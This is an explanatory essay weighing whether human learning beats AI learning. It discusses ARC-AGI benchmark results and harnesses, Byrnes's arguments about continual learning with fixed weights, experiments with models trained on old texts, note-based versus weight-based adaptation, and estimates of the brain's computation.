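Researchers could separate some of these explanations by teaching people and a trained model a subject that is new to both, such as an invented system of mathematics with its own symbols. They would give both the same lessons and plot their scores against the number of examples. Some people would choose their own examples, while others would study examples someone else had chosen. If most of people's advantage over the model disappeared in the second group, self-chosen experience would be the likely cause of that advantage. Disguising anything that resembled objects, space or ordinary numbers would show how much people relied on earlier knowledge. If people still learned from far fewer examples than the model, the best remaining explanation would be a better algorithm. Puzzle tests that allow only a few attempts already come fairly close to this design.

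Such an experiment can't show whether adults' earlier knowledge is innate. To test that, researchers would need to train a network with no built-in knowledge on recordings of most of a child's waking life, perhaps 100 times as much as Vong and colleagues had for Sam. If the network learned to talk and reason like the child, that would show that innate structure isn't necessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network could not have acted on the world as the child did.

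BabyLM could produce the strongest evidence against the view that human intelligence depends on learning algorithms that machine learning lacks. If an ordinary network, trained by backpropagation on 100 million words with no help from a larger model, could learn a new board game from its rules as well as a thirteen-year-old, developers would have matched an important part of human sample efficiency without finding the cortex's algorithm. Byrnes would have the evidence he currently lacks if a network with a different learning rule did this on the same text, and the best networks trained by backpropagation still failed however much computation they used.

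## Learning an unfamiliar task from few attempts

The best-known puzzles of this kind are the ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. He designed them so that people could solve them without practice and developers could not prepare an AI for them just by giving it more data. For several years, they were among the best evidence that people have a general ability that AI lacks. The leading models caught up in 2026, and the dispute is now about how they did so.

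### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning. A program that plays well may not be, because its developers can build in their own knowledge of chess or supply unlimited training data.

He illustrates the second method with a program that stores game situations with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar one in its memory and makes the same move. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game, but it would be no better at learning the next one.

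Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and get ten hours of practice at games that neither they nor their developers knew about in advance. The one that then plays better is more intelligent by this definition. The definition is close to sample efficiency but also accounts for built-in knowledge and for how much the new task differs from familiar ones.

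In 2019 Chollet thought deep learning worked much like the program with the stored moves. In his view, it coped with small variations on its training examples but needed examples of nearly every kind of case. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet expected that more data would keep improving skill at known tasks without improving the ability to learn new ones. He allowed that later methods based on deep learning might do better, but he suggested building systems that search for short programs made from hand-coded ideas about objects, numbers and space.

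### From puzzles to games

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid shows part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the second grid, the line continues until it hits the obstacle and bounces off. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, often require several rules at once. People took about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

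ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple video games played without instructions. The screen shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and the player can press a few keys or click on a square. The player must find out by experimenting what each action does, what to avoid and how to win. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. In one game, tu93, the player has to discover that the grid is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

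The score for completing a level depends on how many actions the player needed:

score = (h ÷ a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number a typical person took, counting only people who finished the level. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25 per cent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so a model that matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40 per cent. Only actions in the game count, and the model can think for as long as it likes between them.

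The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, says people can solve all the games. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that ten members of the public tried each game and that the foundation considered a game for the test if at least two finished it. An average person would therefore probably fail some of the games, and a model that scores 100 per cent has done better than most people would.

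### The scores

LLMs trained only to predict text did badly even on the first version of ARC-AGI, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest of them were still doing badly on it in March 2026. Scores rose when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's models went from 3.0 per cent (o3, May 2025) to 92.5 per cent (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026). Chollet was right that scaling up text prediction would not be enough, but the models that succeeded were still deep learning systems trained by backpropagation, and they did not require hand-coded ideas about objects and space.

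Models improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3. The best score at its release was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July, up from its predecessor's 0.43 per cent, according to Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent later that month. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one test setup and 99.9 per cent in another. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent in October and, in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent.

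### What the two harnesses show

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the programs that show the model each new screen and send its actions back to the game. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the developer's own tools for managing context, the information given to the model. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the older parts of a long game.

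ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results and the cost of each run at different settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
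| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning on the adapter than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. But the adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so Astra still had to work out the rules. The model also matters. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent when OpenAI tested it with similar tools. OpenAI described this as a tripling, so its own starting figure must have been about 13 per cent, not the official 7.8.

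Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses built for the test, because these can supply a human strategy that works only on certain games. In one experiment, a harness from Duke University that did this raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at zero on another.

The Duke result is also relevant to why the early scores were so low. *ARC-AGI-3* takes it as proof that models could read the screen well enough, since Opus 4.6 received the game in the same format both times. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception matters more than planning in these games, because a model can receive the screen as a grid of numbers, whereas a person sees shapes at once. If perception was the main obstacle, the early scores understated how well models could learn.

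The adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought after every key press. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness. For these games, at least, much of what Astra lacked on the standard harness was a way to keep track of its own thinking, and engineers could supply that without a new learning rule. Astra's weights stayed fixed, so this was in-context learning, and the result doesn't show that a model can keep building for weeks on what it learns.

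With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could solve the games. Astra also invented a shorthand for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" in a game with adjustable bars. When a third harness let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through the maze in tu93, then added others for the guards and patrols. This is a little like the program search Chollet had proposed, except that the model wrote the programs itself.

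### A new ability, or a lot of practice?

These results may mean that LLMs have acquired the ability Chollet said they lacked. The official scores came from private games, which the foundation deliberately made different from the public ones. It also checked for overlap by asking whether one program could solve two games and still be much shorter than two separate programs. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize now calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

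The other possible explanation is that developers have trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A model can invent puzzles, try to solve them and check its answers, and developers can then train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of examples, enough to make a private puzzle fairly familiar. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The instructions had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC.

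For ARC-AGI-3, the evidence is less direct. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. It also describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect this if Opus 5 had practised a certain kind of game, but the results don't establish what Anthropic trained it on, and they are for a weaker model than Astra.

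A model can do well on one ARC format and badly on the next. In October, a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.81 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent and 2.55 per cent. The games in ARC-AGI-3 may need abilities that the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 don't, such as exploration and a good memory for past moves. But if a high score on ARC-AGI-2 showed a general ability to learn new tasks, the drop should have been smaller.

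The people who took the test had practice too, since most adults have played games. Chollet's definition requires comparing how much relevant experience the people and the AI had, but AI developers don't publish enough about their training to make that possible. If Astra had trained on a million similar games, it could need fewer actions than a person in a new game and still be less intelligent by his definition.

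### Search and cost

Some earlier successes on ARC depended on search. The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20 per cent on the first version by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, the winning system scored 12.58 per cent by learning which actions were likely to change the screen and exploring as many of them as it could. The final scoring rule penalises this kind of search by lowering the score for every wasted action.

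Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter with reasoning set to "none". It could still write out some of its thinking in its replies, but most of that score can't be explained by a long hidden search, in which a model tests many possible rules in its reasoning without using any actions. If the score doesn't reflect a new general ability, practice on similar games is therefore a more plausible explanation than search.

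Astra's best run was expensive, though, at $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid people $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they solved. Astra therefore cost roughly 20 to 27 times as much per game as a person. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost 0.067 cents, but that is not comparable with Astra's price, which has to cover chips and other business costs as well as power.

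Models are cheaper on the older puzzles. In late 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for $2.20 a puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90 per cent the following July, at a cost Alberto describes as negligible. Cost is therefore a weak basis for claiming a lasting human advantage, though it still matters to anyone choosing between a model and a person.

### The test that would still count for the brain

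*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may measure skill at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict performance on anything else. They may predict it poorly, judging by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 games that many people can finish.

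The games are also short, typically taking successful players about eight minutes, and ARC Prize notes that their rules are predictable and their goals fixed, unlike much of real life. All these scores are therefore consistent with Byrnes's claim that LLMs lack a human ability to figure things out over long periods.

A better test would use a format that no developer has seen before, and the first day's scores would be the most informative. ARC-AGI-3 began as such a test, and the best models scored below 1 per cent. If models also start near zero on the next new format while untrained people can solve it, and catch up only after developers have had months to prepare, that would be good evidence that models learn one kind of task at a time and people don't. If new models match people on the first day, one of the best arguments that human intelligence depends on learning algorithms that machine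 learning lacks will no longer hold.

In 2019, Chollet suggested a way to make such a test. A referee would take a game that an AI had mastered and invent variants with new kinds of play, which the developers would not see in advance. The AI would be scored on how much experience it needed to reach a set level of skill at each variant, adjusted for how hard it was to generalize from the original game to that variant. To compare the AI with the brain, researchers would also have to test people who knew the original game. To test what Byrnes has in mind, they would need variants that have unclear goals and take days to learn. They would also have to let the AI keep its reasoning between moves, since otherwise it might fail only because it had forgotten what it was doing.

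## Learning new concepts after training ends

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of short games with its weights fixed. A job that takes months to master also requires continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most LLMs lack this ability because their weights stop changing once training ends. Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of AGI depends heavily on how soon developers solve this problem.

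Byrnes thinks developers mistake the problem for a loss of information, which they try to fix by saving notes or letting the model read a longer input. Someone who has spent 20 years in a profession has new ways of thinking as well as more facts, and no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the same job tomorrow. Byrnes would expect a group of brilliant people sealed off from the world for 100 years to develop new sciences, but he doesn't expect this of a sealed group of LLMs with fixed weights, however much they could read at once.

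### Copying a learner

In March 2026 Byrnes argued that a model can't acquire continual learning by imitation. In his example, a transformer is trained to predict each move that DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing network, makes while learning the game Breakout, starting with its first random moves. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. It might play like DQN as a beginner or as an expert. Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving for another ten million moves until it played better than DQN ever had in the training data, as a real learning program might.

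DQN improves because a program keeps changing its roughly 1.7 million weights. To imitate this, the frozen transformer would have to represent those changing weights in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its input, and work out the effect of millions of updates. An ideal learner that considered every possible program could discover DQN's learning algorithm and run it, but a real transformer ends up with whatever weights predict the moves best, and it can predict them well by estimating the player's skill and playing at that level.

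LLMs probably have enough storage to learn new concepts after training. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 keeps about 164,000 numbers in memory for every token it reads, so the memory for 11 tokens could hold all of DQN's weights. The difficulty is that each update to the weights depends on the one before it. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a transformer layer can carry out roughly one step of the kind of weight correction used in training, using examples in the input. A model with 100 layers might therefore imitate about 100 such steps in one pass, but not millions. Byrnes accepts that LLMs could reproduce what a person learns in a minute.

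Some experiments seem to contradict Byrnes. In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer on records of reinforcement learning programs as they improved, and reported that it could then improve at new tasks with its weights fixed. Byrnes thinks the tasks were too simple and too similar. He compares such a model to someone who beats a video-game villain in five minutes after watching a friend spend an hour finding its weak point. In his view, that person hasn't learned how to work out the next game.

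To separate the two, he suggests training the imitator on records that end well before the teacher masters the game, then checking whether the imitator keeps improving past the best play in them. A commenter on his post tried something similar with a small network that imitated a method for choosing among slot machines. The network trained on runs of 50 choices but kept learning up to the hundredth. However, that method only keeps a tally and an average for each machine, which is far easier to imitate than changes to a million weights.

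Byrnes extends the argument to reinforcement learning, so he doesn't think any kind of training could make a fixed network learn the way people do over years. But he expects that when someone builds a continual learner, it will be an ordinary program that changes its weights step by step, perhaps by the same methods that train networks today. His argument therefore counts against keeping the weights fixed, but not against using backpropagation to change them.

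### An LLM that has never seen linear algebra

Linear algebra is the mathematics of vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers that transform vectors). Byrnes imagines training an LLM on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed, then putting a pile of linear algebra textbooks in its input. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions whose answers weren't in the books or add anything to the subject. A person with the same books could do both after weeks or months of study.

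The subject is a good choice because its concepts build on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix, for example, is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks along its own line. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) maps the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long and points the same way, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. It maps (1, 0) to (2, 1), which lies on a different line, so (1, 0) is not an eigenvector. To follow this, a reader has to know what vectors and matrices are and how to multiply a vector by a matrix. Later chapters use eigenvectors to define further concepts.

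A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer can use what the layer below it computed for that token and all earlier ones, so information only moves upward within a pass. If layer 60 computes a representation of what a matrix is, layer 61 can use it, but layer 4 can't, even when processing a later token.

A model's fixed number of layers limits how many unfamiliar concepts it can understand when each builds on the last. Suppose it needs 12 layers to work out a new concept from its definition. GPT-3, which has 96 layers, could then understand a chain of eight, but not a ninth that depended on all the others, no matter how many textbooks were in the input. A model trained on thousands of uses of the word "eigenvector" can recognize that concept within the first few layers because of what its weights already encode.

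Commenters replied that an LLM can pass conclusions from its last layer back to its first by writing them down, because each token it writes becomes part of its input. A model with 96 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 96,000 layers of computation in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is, write a clear explanation, and then use that explanation when learning about eigenvectors.

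Byrnes answers that such notes only add more explanations to those already in the textbooks. If the model can't understand the textbooks in one pass, it won't understand its own notes either. A student can use her notes because her brain changed while she wrote them. If she could send them back to herself before the course began, she would still need weeks to learn the subject.

One commenter countered that reinforcement learning could train a model to write notes that suit its own early layers. The model could test several explanations and keep the best. Another pointed out that a written token carries little information. GPT-3 chooses each token from about 50,000, so a token conveys at most 16 bits, while the top layer holds 12,288 numbers for it. Developers could avoid this bottleneck without a new learning rule by changing the architecture so that the top layer's numbers feed straight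 back into the bottom layer. Researchers at Meta trained a model to do this in 2024.

Whether notes are enough probably depends on how many levels of new concepts build on one another. A note can explain a new idea in familiar words, as the definition of an eigenvector does with "stretch" and "turn". But if each concept's definition uses two concepts from the level below, explaining a concept four levels above familiar ideas takes 16 of those ideas, which would fit in a short note, while explaining one ten levels above takes 1,024. Byrnes's answer is therefore more convincing for a whole new field than for the first chapters of a textbook.

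Real models have learned some things from books in their input. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But later that year Seth Aycock and colleagues tested several models on the same task and found that most of the benefit came from the translated sentences and very little from the explanations of grammar. This fits Byrnes's suspicion that models copy patterns from their input more easily than they learn concepts from it. Kalamang is also an easier case than linear algebra, because models have already learned about nouns and verbs in training.

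### Models that know only old books

Byrnes said in March that nobody had run his experiment. A partial version appeared the following month, when Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described, in *Introducing talkie*, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) calls it one of the largest models of this kind. The model can't test whether linear algebra can be learned as a new concept, because mathematicians developed it in the nineteenth century, but it could test this for programming languages for digital computers, which did not exist before 1931.

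Levine and colleagues gave a series of these models randomly chosen Python functions as examples, then asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, which includes a lot of code. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the input contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that decoded it. This required changing only a plus sign to a minus, but the model had to recognize that decoding reverses encoding.

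Larger models did better, but the improvement was slow. Byrnes would predict this result, but it supports him only weakly, because talkie is poor at many other things. Its training text is full of scanning errors. In a controlled test, models trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on text that people had transcribed, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that even the largest history-only models correctly recall only a modest share of events from before their cutoff dates. The models in the Python test also got examples but no textbook to explain them.

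Later knowledge can leak into such models too. Talkie has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations, and an earlier version could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed. *A Language Model from 1913* found that talkie and another large model showed knowledge of at most 0.9 per cent of the later events tested, even by a lenient standard. That is too little to explain an ability to write Python, but a single leaked page could spoil a test of whether a model can make a particular discovery.

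In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a smaller model on texts from 1800 to 1875. Given the word "computer" with no explanation, the model described one as a "hypertrophied lung". GPT-1900, whose base model learned from text written before 1900, comes closer to a test of discovery. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, its developer used reinforcement learning to train it to explain why observations such as the photoelectric effect contradict nineteenth-century physics. But this training changed its weights, and *A Language Model from 1913* notes that GPT-1900's developer had also trained it on answers written by modern LLMs.

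A fairer test would train a strong modern model on text with one subject removed, then give textbooks on that subject to both this model and an ordinary one. The difference between their scores on new problems would show how much performance depends on having the concepts in the weights. Levine and colleagues think they can collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. If that model failed, the failure would be harder to blame on general weakness.

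### Notes, memories and changes to the weights

Developers can update a model's weights after release, and many also give deployed agents some form of memory. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes weights as the traditional place to store new learning. It contrasts them with stores outside the model, which people and programs can inspect, edit and search. An agent that fixes software might save a record of each repair and read it before starting the next.

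*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. The researchers tested a model with nine billion weights on 109 tasks in four settings: repairing one software project, managing files, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and correcting queries to one database. Tasks in the same setting had much in common, so experience could help. The researchers scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, and it learned only from its own attempts and the results.

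Without any learning, the model succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.4 per cent when it could read records of its earlier attempts, selected by the best method. Reinforcement learning that also changed the weights raised it only to 51.6 per cent. With the records, the model looked things up less often, but it also tended to skip checks that the current task needed. The weight changes restored some of those checks.

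These results show that notes can provide most of the benefit when an agent keeps working in the same environment. But learning how a particular database is organized means gathering information, which Byrnes already expects notes to help with. None of the tasks required a concept missing from the model's training.

Notes did worse in a study that changed the tasks over time. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on one model with eight billion weights. In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of the gain vanished after the biology stage. The only method that left all three scores at or above their starting levels changed the weights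 while training the model to stay close to its previous answers.

That method, self-distillation, was much worse at replacing outdated facts. The researchers taught the model facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and checked whether it still knew others that had not. With self-distillation, its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Rewriting the instructions worked best for the new facts but made the model worse at some old ones. Reinforcement learning gave a smaller gain on the new facts without harming the old ones. It did badly in a third test, where the model had to predict share prices from company reports, because the rewards were too unreliable.

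Harrington and colleagues conclude that instructions alone are not enough in most of these situations and that no single method handles them all. They caution that larger models, or models that reason before answering, might behave differently. A person can learn biology without forgetting finance, or learn that a country has a new president without getting confused about its capital. This may be partly because the hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex learns more slowly.

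Updating weights used to be slow as well as risky, but Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, found a way to do it in under a second. They trained a second network to read a document and produce a small set of changes to an LLM's weights. For a grid of weights W, the new weights are

W′ = W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. (The full formula also scales BA by a learned number.) If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million weights. With B only eight columns wide and A eight rows high, they have 64,000 numbers between them, or 0.4 per cent as many.

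The researchers trained the second network by comparing two copies of the LLM, one with the document in its input and the other with only the weight changes. Training made the second copy's answers more like the first's. The method could store a four-digit number hidden in a text of about 40,000 tokens, five times as long as the LLM could read at once. On a standard reading test, the altered model achieved 82.5 per cent of the score that the same model achieved with the passage in its input.

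The teacher in Doc-to-LoRA is the LLM itself with the document in front of it, so if the LLM can't understand the linear algebra textbook, the weight changes won't supply that understanding. But a model could take one chapter at a time. Once the meaning of "matrix" was in its weights, the early layers could recognize it, leaving the later layers to process eigenvectors in the next chapter. This would avoid the limit on serial depth without a new learning rule, since backpropagation trains the second network.

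Byrnes doesn't count Doc-to-LoRA as real continual learning. He accepts that a loop in which LLMs keep training on their own discoveries would count, but doubts it would produce useful new concepts without people's help. The reading tests and the experiments with agents can't settle this, because they measure whether a model can keep what it has learned, not whether it can build a new subject on it.

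### The hardest case for the sceptics

LLMs have produced mathematics that nobody had written down before. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) that one of its internal systems had proved that they could.

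International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. OpenAI then set roughly 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes. After 88 hours they had a proof, which describes a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while the fluid's total energy stays finite. The agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million per agent.

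Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This makes an error in the reasoning unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the Lean version states the original problem correctly. According to International Business Times, nobody had independently verified the proof when OpenAI announced it. Quanta Magazine headlined its article *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, requires a solution to be published and then to survive two years of scrutiny, so it can't accept this one before late 2028. OpenAI says it won't claim the money.

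The origin of the work is also disputed. OpenAI said it started on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Their result turned out to concern a version of the Euler equations with an outside force, and OpenAI acknowledged that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved that version first. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. A proof that relied on someone else's unpublished idea would be weaker evidence that AI can invent.

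In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs, and TNW reported OpenAI's warning that the results without them could contain errors.

In March, before either announcement, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. He can still object, as he did to the unit distance result, that the solution used familiar concepts. Thousands of papers discuss vortices and the breakdown of smooth flows, so the model's weights already contained the concepts it needed to understand the question. Finding a flow that breaks down may have required only a new combination of those concepts. Byrnes had also objected that an earlier AI mathematician relied on Lean to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without a proof checker. That objection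 is weaker here, because the Lean version came after the proof.

The proof does count against a broad version of Byrnes's claim about notes. Each agent wrote far more than a million-token input can hold, so the work must have depended on summaries and messages. If the agents' weights stayed fixed for those 88 hours, notes were enough to sustain a very long chain of new reasoning. Byrnes's claim could still be true if it applies only to new concepts, but it then covers much less of what scientists do.

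It should become clearer whether the proof contains a new concept as other people use it. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994 with a new method that mathematicians then used to prove many other results. If mathematicians start to use definitions from OpenAI's proof on problems in other areas, Byrnes's position will be much harder to defend. The 722 manuscripts allow a similar check. Separate answers would fit his view, but if later manuscripts depend on concepts that the model introduced in earlier ones, they would look like the beginning of a field.

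### A language with nobody to copy

Byrnes's favourite example of human invention is Nicaraguan Sign Language. Before the 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another and communicated with their families through homemade gestures. A school for deaf children opened in Managua in 1977, and by 1983 two schools there had about 400 pupils. The staff tried to teach them spoken Spanish and lip-reading, with little success, while the children signed to each other in the playground and on the bus.

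The grammar took more than one generation of pupils to develop. In a study published in 2004, Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek showed signers a cartoon of a cat rolling down a steep street. When hearing people described the scene, they usually showed the rolling and the descent in a single gesture, and the first pupils often did the same. Signers who joined the schools later usually made one sign for rolling and then another for going down. Separate signs are more useful because people can combine them with other signs to describe something that rolls upwards or slides down.

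The younger children had older signers to copy, but they produced a more systematic language than the one they saw. Imperfect imitation can have this effect. In 2008 Simon Kirby and colleagues taught people made-up words for pictures of moving coloured shapes, then used each person's answers, mistakes included, to teach the next. The words began as random strings. After ten rounds, parts of the words in some of the languages stood for particular colours, shapes or movements, though nobody had meant to design a system. So a chain of imitators can create a pattern that no teacher demonstrated, at least when they are people who can remember only part of what they learn.

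Artificial agents have also invented signals without a language to copy. In Mordatch and Abbeel's 2017 experiment, agents moved around a simulated space with coloured landmarks. Each agent had private goals, some of which only another agent could carry out, such as getting the green agent to go to the blue landmark. The agents could send symbols that had no meaning at first. Backpropagation adjusted their networks to increase a shared reward, and the agents came to use separate symbols for the action, the place and the agent, much as the younger Nicaraguan signers separated rolling from descending. When the researchers removed the symbols, some agents learned to point or guide each other.

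The researchers had to encourage this structure by rewarding the agents for using a small vocabulary. Otherwise the agents could have used a different symbol for every message. The agents also needed a huge number of practice rounds and invented only a few symbols, while the Nicaraguan children created a language in which people can gossip and tell stories. The agents' success doesn't count against Byrnes's argument about fixed weights, because their weights kept changing as they practised.

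## Comparing the computation of brains and of AI training

For a machine, every round of such practice requires computation. If the brain learns with much less computation than AI models do, as well as less data, that would be another reason to think it has a better learning algorithm. Researchers usually measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second.

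### How much the brain computes

Carlsmith made his 2020 estimate for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that wanted to know when AI might match people. He estimated how much computation would be enough to do the brain's work, given the right software, rather than the smallest amount that could do it. He compares this to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks would be enough for a new one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a cleverer design might use fewer.

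His main method is to count the signals that cross synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A computer would also have to work out when each of about 10¹¹ neurons should fire. He allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which also gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks the computation needed for learning probably falls within the same range, and that the brain's other signals, many of them slower, add little.

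Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from a network that recognizes objects in pictures. The network needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If the network does the work of 1 per cent of the visual cortex, and doing it as well as a person would take 100 times the computation, the whole visual cortex would need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The visual cortex has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. This is consistent with the first method, but Carlsmith calls some of the inputs "very made-up".

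Estimates based on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, vary much more. Scaling up from a simple program that detects edges and motion gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's cells gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. The estimate depends heavily on how much of a cell's behaviour a computer has to reproduce.

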